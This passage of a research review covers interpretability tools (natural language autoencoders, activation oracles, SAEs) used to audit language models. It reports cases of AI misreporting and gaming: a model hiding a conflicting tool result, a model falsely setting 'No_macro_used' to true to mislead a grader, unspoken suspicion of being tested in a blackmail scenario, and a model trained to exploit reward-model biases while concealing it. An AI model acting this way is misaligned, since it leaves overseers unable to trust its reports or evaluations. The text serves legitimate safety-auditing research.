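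The examples are good evidence because they don't depend on the NLA, but proving that they caused the switching would require retraining the model without them. An investigator with only the transcripts might also have thought of bad translations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues doubt that a question-answering method would have helped as much, since nobody would have known to ask whether the model thought the user was Russian. Even if someone had asked, a "yes" could have been a guess prompted by the question.

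### Text and labelled features on the same transcript

In another transcript, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. Their conclusion relies on the absence of earlier references to deception, which is weak evidence.

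They checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to a particular output. A feature labelled "ends in 91" was active on the original problem, and one labelled "ends in 92" was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the "ends in 91" feature contributed more.

Both methods indicate that the earlier calculation had the stronger influence. The graph also estimates how strong each influence was and shows where it came from. An NLA can't do this because it describes one activation at a time, so readers have to infer any link between tokens. The NLA's text gave a reason to ask whether the model was being deceptive, which a graph of two competing numbers can't settle. More generally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between SAE features and NLA explanations, but the explanations were often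 more specific than the features. A matching feature can therefore support an explanation's general theme without confirming its details.

During the audit of Mythos Preview, the model had to complete a task without using macros, but it used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. NLA explanations described this as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. The transcript is enough to show that the variable's value was wrong. The explanations add a motive, which an auditor most wants to know but can't verify by rereading the transcript.

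### Measuring unspoken suspicion of a test

If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, the result is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It declined, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but an NLA explanation contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

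To measure such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the explanations for those tokens. A transcript counted as test-aware if at least one explanation indicated that the model thought it was in a test. Explanations that only named the format of an exam question did not count. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 percent.

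By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, though it never wrote that it was. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports 26 percent for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1 percent for real conversations on Claude.ai. The measured rate exceeded 5 percent in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test.

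The percentages depend heavily on the rule that a transcript counts if at least one of its 50 explanations is graded as test-aware. If each explanation independently had a 0.35 percent chance of being graded that way, about 16 percent of transcripts would count. The researchers accept that the rule is arbitrary and that 16 percent is not an estimate of how strongly or how often the model believes it is in a test. They recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

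Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so they changed things that should affect it and checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction:

- They compared evaluations with real use, where awareness was much lower. Two of 50 internal coding transcripts still counted as test-aware, and both turned out to be conversations about designing evaluations.
- They took the difference between activations for a prompt that said the model was being tested and activations for a similar prompt that didn't. Adding this direction to the model's activations raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness.
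- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a request for help from someone who had just made a compound in a lab. Awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

These results make it unlikely that the grader was responding to random confabulations, but they are weaker evidence that the model believed it was being tested. The two conversations about designing evaluations show that the measure can respond to testing as a topic, and the added direction might represent that topic too. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic might also lower the measure without changing what the model believed. The verbalizer is a trained copy of the model, so it might infer from an activation about an exam-like question that there is a test, even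 if the model had not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that the verbalizer has less opportunity for such inferences because it receives only one activation, but they call this speculation.

The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, the model stated its suspicion of a test more often than the NLA detected it. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response of thousands, but even the explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion didn't mention it.

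### An auditing game with a hidden motive

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to hide something and test whether an investigator can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on invented documents about an Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models supposedly gave such recipes higher scores.

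The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. To win, it had to discover that the model's odd habits exploited what the model had learned were flaws in reward models. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA won 12 to 15 percent of the time without access to the training data, while agents without an NLA won less than 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools.

Agents with an SAE found features for single habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the motive behind them. The SAE was trained on generic text and apparently had no feature for a known bias of reward models. An NLA can describe that idea in ordinary words, so its free text can cover concepts missing from the SAE's dictionary.

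The comparison involves more than vocabulary because the NLA's verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation. Although the NLA was trained on the same generic text, its verbalizer had already learned about the Oxford study, and its explanations sometimes named the study even for a generic prompt. Denamganaï mentions research by Li and colleagues, who found that explanations from such readers often reflect the reader's own knowledge instead of the target model's. Whose knowledge they reflect hardly matters for identifying the secret in this game, since both models learned it from the same documents, but it matters for the claim that the motive was active when the model added chocolate to a recipe.

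The choice of layer also favoured the NLA. Earlier research had located a feature for reward-model biases near the middle of the network, and the researchers trained the NLA there. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The researchers had also changed the grading rules of an earlier study to give more credit to evidence from inside the model, which probably helped the NLA. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents found. They also did not help agents who could search the documents from the first stage of training, because those agents quickly found the Oxford study.

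### Does the text add anything to the transcript?

Denamganaï also reports Li and colleagues' finding that a reader can solve existing benchmarks for such methods from the transcript alone. A fair test therefore has to compare an investigator who has the transcript and a tool with one who has only the transcript. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for behaviour that nobody had deliberately trained into a model.

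An AI agent first looked for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min) and misstated the range of the function's results in 26 of 30 answers. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 answers was wrong, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

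Karvonen and colleagues turned such experiments into claims that a specific edit would change the behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed the frequency of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 used the transcript to estimate the probability that each claim was true. In other runs it could also use one of three tools up to five times: an NLA, an activation oracle that answered questions about activations, or an SAE that listed the 15 most active features at each token with their written labels.

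None of the tools improved on the transcript alone for either model studied. This was also true with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and when Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings. Opus did use the tools' output, which sometimes helped, for instance by revealing an association that the model had memorised. But the output misled Opus or left out the relevant information often enough to cancel the benefit.

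The tools usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. A judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other in the NLA's output for only 0.6 percent of the true claims. This fits Šekrst and Geld's argument that an NLA can identify a state without explaining its role.

The contrast with the auditing game has several possible explanations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the game uses behaviour implanted by narrow training, and results from such models may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The hidden motive was also absent from the transcript, while the causes in the new test were mostly in the prompt, where Opus could read them. Finally, every claim in the new test already named a possible cause, so the test doesn't measure how useful the NLA is for coming up with one, as it was in the language-switching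 case.

### A list of answers or free text

Activation oracles can answer in free text or choose from a list, so the two formats can be compared directly. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. There were 20 such models for each of four oracles, all with different words. The oracle had to name the word from the activations of a model that had just read a request such as "Hint me", without seeing the text itself.

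In one version, the oracle answered freely. In the other, the researchers calculated the probability the oracle assigned to each of the 20 words and took the most probable word as its answer. Guessing at random from the list would be right 5 percent of the time.

| Model | Correct in free text | Correct with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.4% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.7% | 59.0% |
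| Gemma-3-27B | 43.3% | 55.0% |

In nearly all of the wrong free answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words and instead wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing. In a third to a half of these cases, the list version found the right word. The oracle had therefore extracted more from the activations than its free answers showed. The specific word was missing from those answers because generic words had taken probability away from it.

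The list also made it easier to know when to trust an answer. Of the half of the answers to which the oracle gave the highest probability, at least 90% were correct. Asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless. For Gemma-2-9B, it wrote "100" almost every time. Without a list, Torrielli and colleagues recommend asking the same question 20 times and using the share of matching answers as the measure of confidence.

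Every list in this study contained the right word. The list version would pick one of the 20 words even if none were right, so an auditor needs some reason to believe that the list is complete. Someone searching for an unknown motive has no such list. An auditor could take candidates from free text and have the oracle score them, much as Gong and colleagues did with phrases, but this would still miss any candidate that never appears in the free text.

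### Generic words in readings of fine-tuned models

Auditors often receive a fine-tuned copy of a model, one trained further for a purpose. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that training a new NLA for every copy would cost more than the audit. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues tested whether existing NLAs work on such copies. For most lightly fine-tuned models, the NLAs reconstructed activations about as well as for the original model or slightly worse. The NLA was unusable for a version of Qwen trained on a huge amount of code.

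They also wanted the text to describe what the fine-tuning had changed. They ran the same input through the copy and the original, subtracted one activation from the other, and gave the verbalizer the difference:

Δ = h_copy − h_original.

Anything that both models represent in the same way should cancel out. A test of this used models with secret words and neutral prompts unrelated to the secrets. For most of the models, the text contained the secret word at some token, often one before the user's prompt.

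But "book", and to a lesser extent "song", appeared often in the explanations for all the models, whatever their secrets. This made the NLA seem especially successful with the two models whose secrets were "book" and "song". An auditor with only one model couldn't have noticed this pattern. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found it by checking how often each model's explanations named the other models' secrets. Other auditors could run the same simple test with any set of unrelated fine-tuned models.

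Generic phrases caused a different problem with three models trained to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An AI agent read the explanations and guessed what the training had changed, and a grader scored its guess from 1 to 5. The average score was 2.67 with the NLA, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 1.80 for an agent that could only chat with the models. The NLA's text tended to start with a description of the genre, such as "blog-style article tone", and mentioned finance only in passing. Because the genre labels recurred in almost every explanation, the agent took them for the main finding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for recurring themes, but here the recurring theme came from the NLA's tendency to describe genre.

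Further training on activation differences reduced the first problem for Qwen. In models that the NLA hadn't trained on, the share of explanations naming the right secret rose from 9.2 to 35.8 percent, while the wrong secrets mostly stayed below 2 percent. For Gemma, the share rose only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent.

### Anthropic's assessment in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) announced that the team now focuses on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so people who monitor only what a model writes may miss more. Another is that investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

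The team has found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but has made good progress in turning activations into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. That seems right given the results above, because a monitor often has to act on a single reading before anyone can look for independent evidence.

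### Teaching grandmasters with chess positions

The audits all relied on words. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead used examples to teach people concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. The examples were chess positions with the moves AlphaZero would play.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. To find a concept, Schut and colleagues compared the line of play that the search preferred with a worse line that it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the network's activations after t moves of the better and the worse line. They looked for the direction v that solves

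minimise ‖v‖₁, such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The preferred line should therefore always extend at least as far along v as the rejected one, and v should have as few large entries as possible. An all-zero v would also meet these conditions, so the calculation needs some margin to exclude it. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers used several rejected lines per position to make it less likely that v mixed unrelated ideas.

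Most directions found this way are useless for teaching, because they apply to only one position or represent something players already know. Schut and colleagues first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. They chose a version that rarely made the same moves as the final one in positions showing the concept, trained it on some of these positions, and tested whether it found the right moves in others. This step removed 97.6 percent of the concepts. In the examples they show, training on positions for the concept helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

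The researchers next filtered the concepts for novelty. They had already limited the search to positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. For this filter, they recorded activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from the main directions in the AlphaZero-game activations than from the same number of main directions in the human-game activations. This removed another 27.1 percent, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 initial concepts.

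This filter compares the positions that occur in games, but a grandmaster may understand an idea that rarely comes up. In one of the concepts that passed, a bishop provokes a weakening pawn move and then retreats. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this is familiar from human play, but they consider the queen sacrifice it makes possible several moves later potentially new.

Four grandmasters each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and afterward solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

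| Grandmaster | Puzzles before and after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 each | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 each | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 each | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 each | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the lines and 24 of 52 afterwards. All four improved, though one solved only one more puzzle than before. The final puzzles may also have been easier, since Schut and colleagues say that difficulty varied and they did not swap the order of the two sets for some players.

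Even if the improvement is real, the grandmasters may have learned something more general than the individual concepts. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a strong player might expect more sacrifices and quiet preparatory moves. The experiment with the student program controlled for this by training another copy on random positions, but the experiment with the grandmasters had no such control. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts before solving the same final puzzles.

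The study also can't show that examples teach better than words, since nobody received a written explanation. Schut and colleagues described one concept in words, as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses, and linked it to concepts with existing names, such as "space" and "recapture". A grandmaster couldn't work out which move to play from either description, and both would fit many ordinary plans. The player who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles on it before studying and two of four afterwards.

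With another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected it in a later one because it left the opponent with extra material. The grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose something else. These answers counted as wrong, so the scores may understate how well the players had learned to recognise ideas that they didn't yet trust enough to play.
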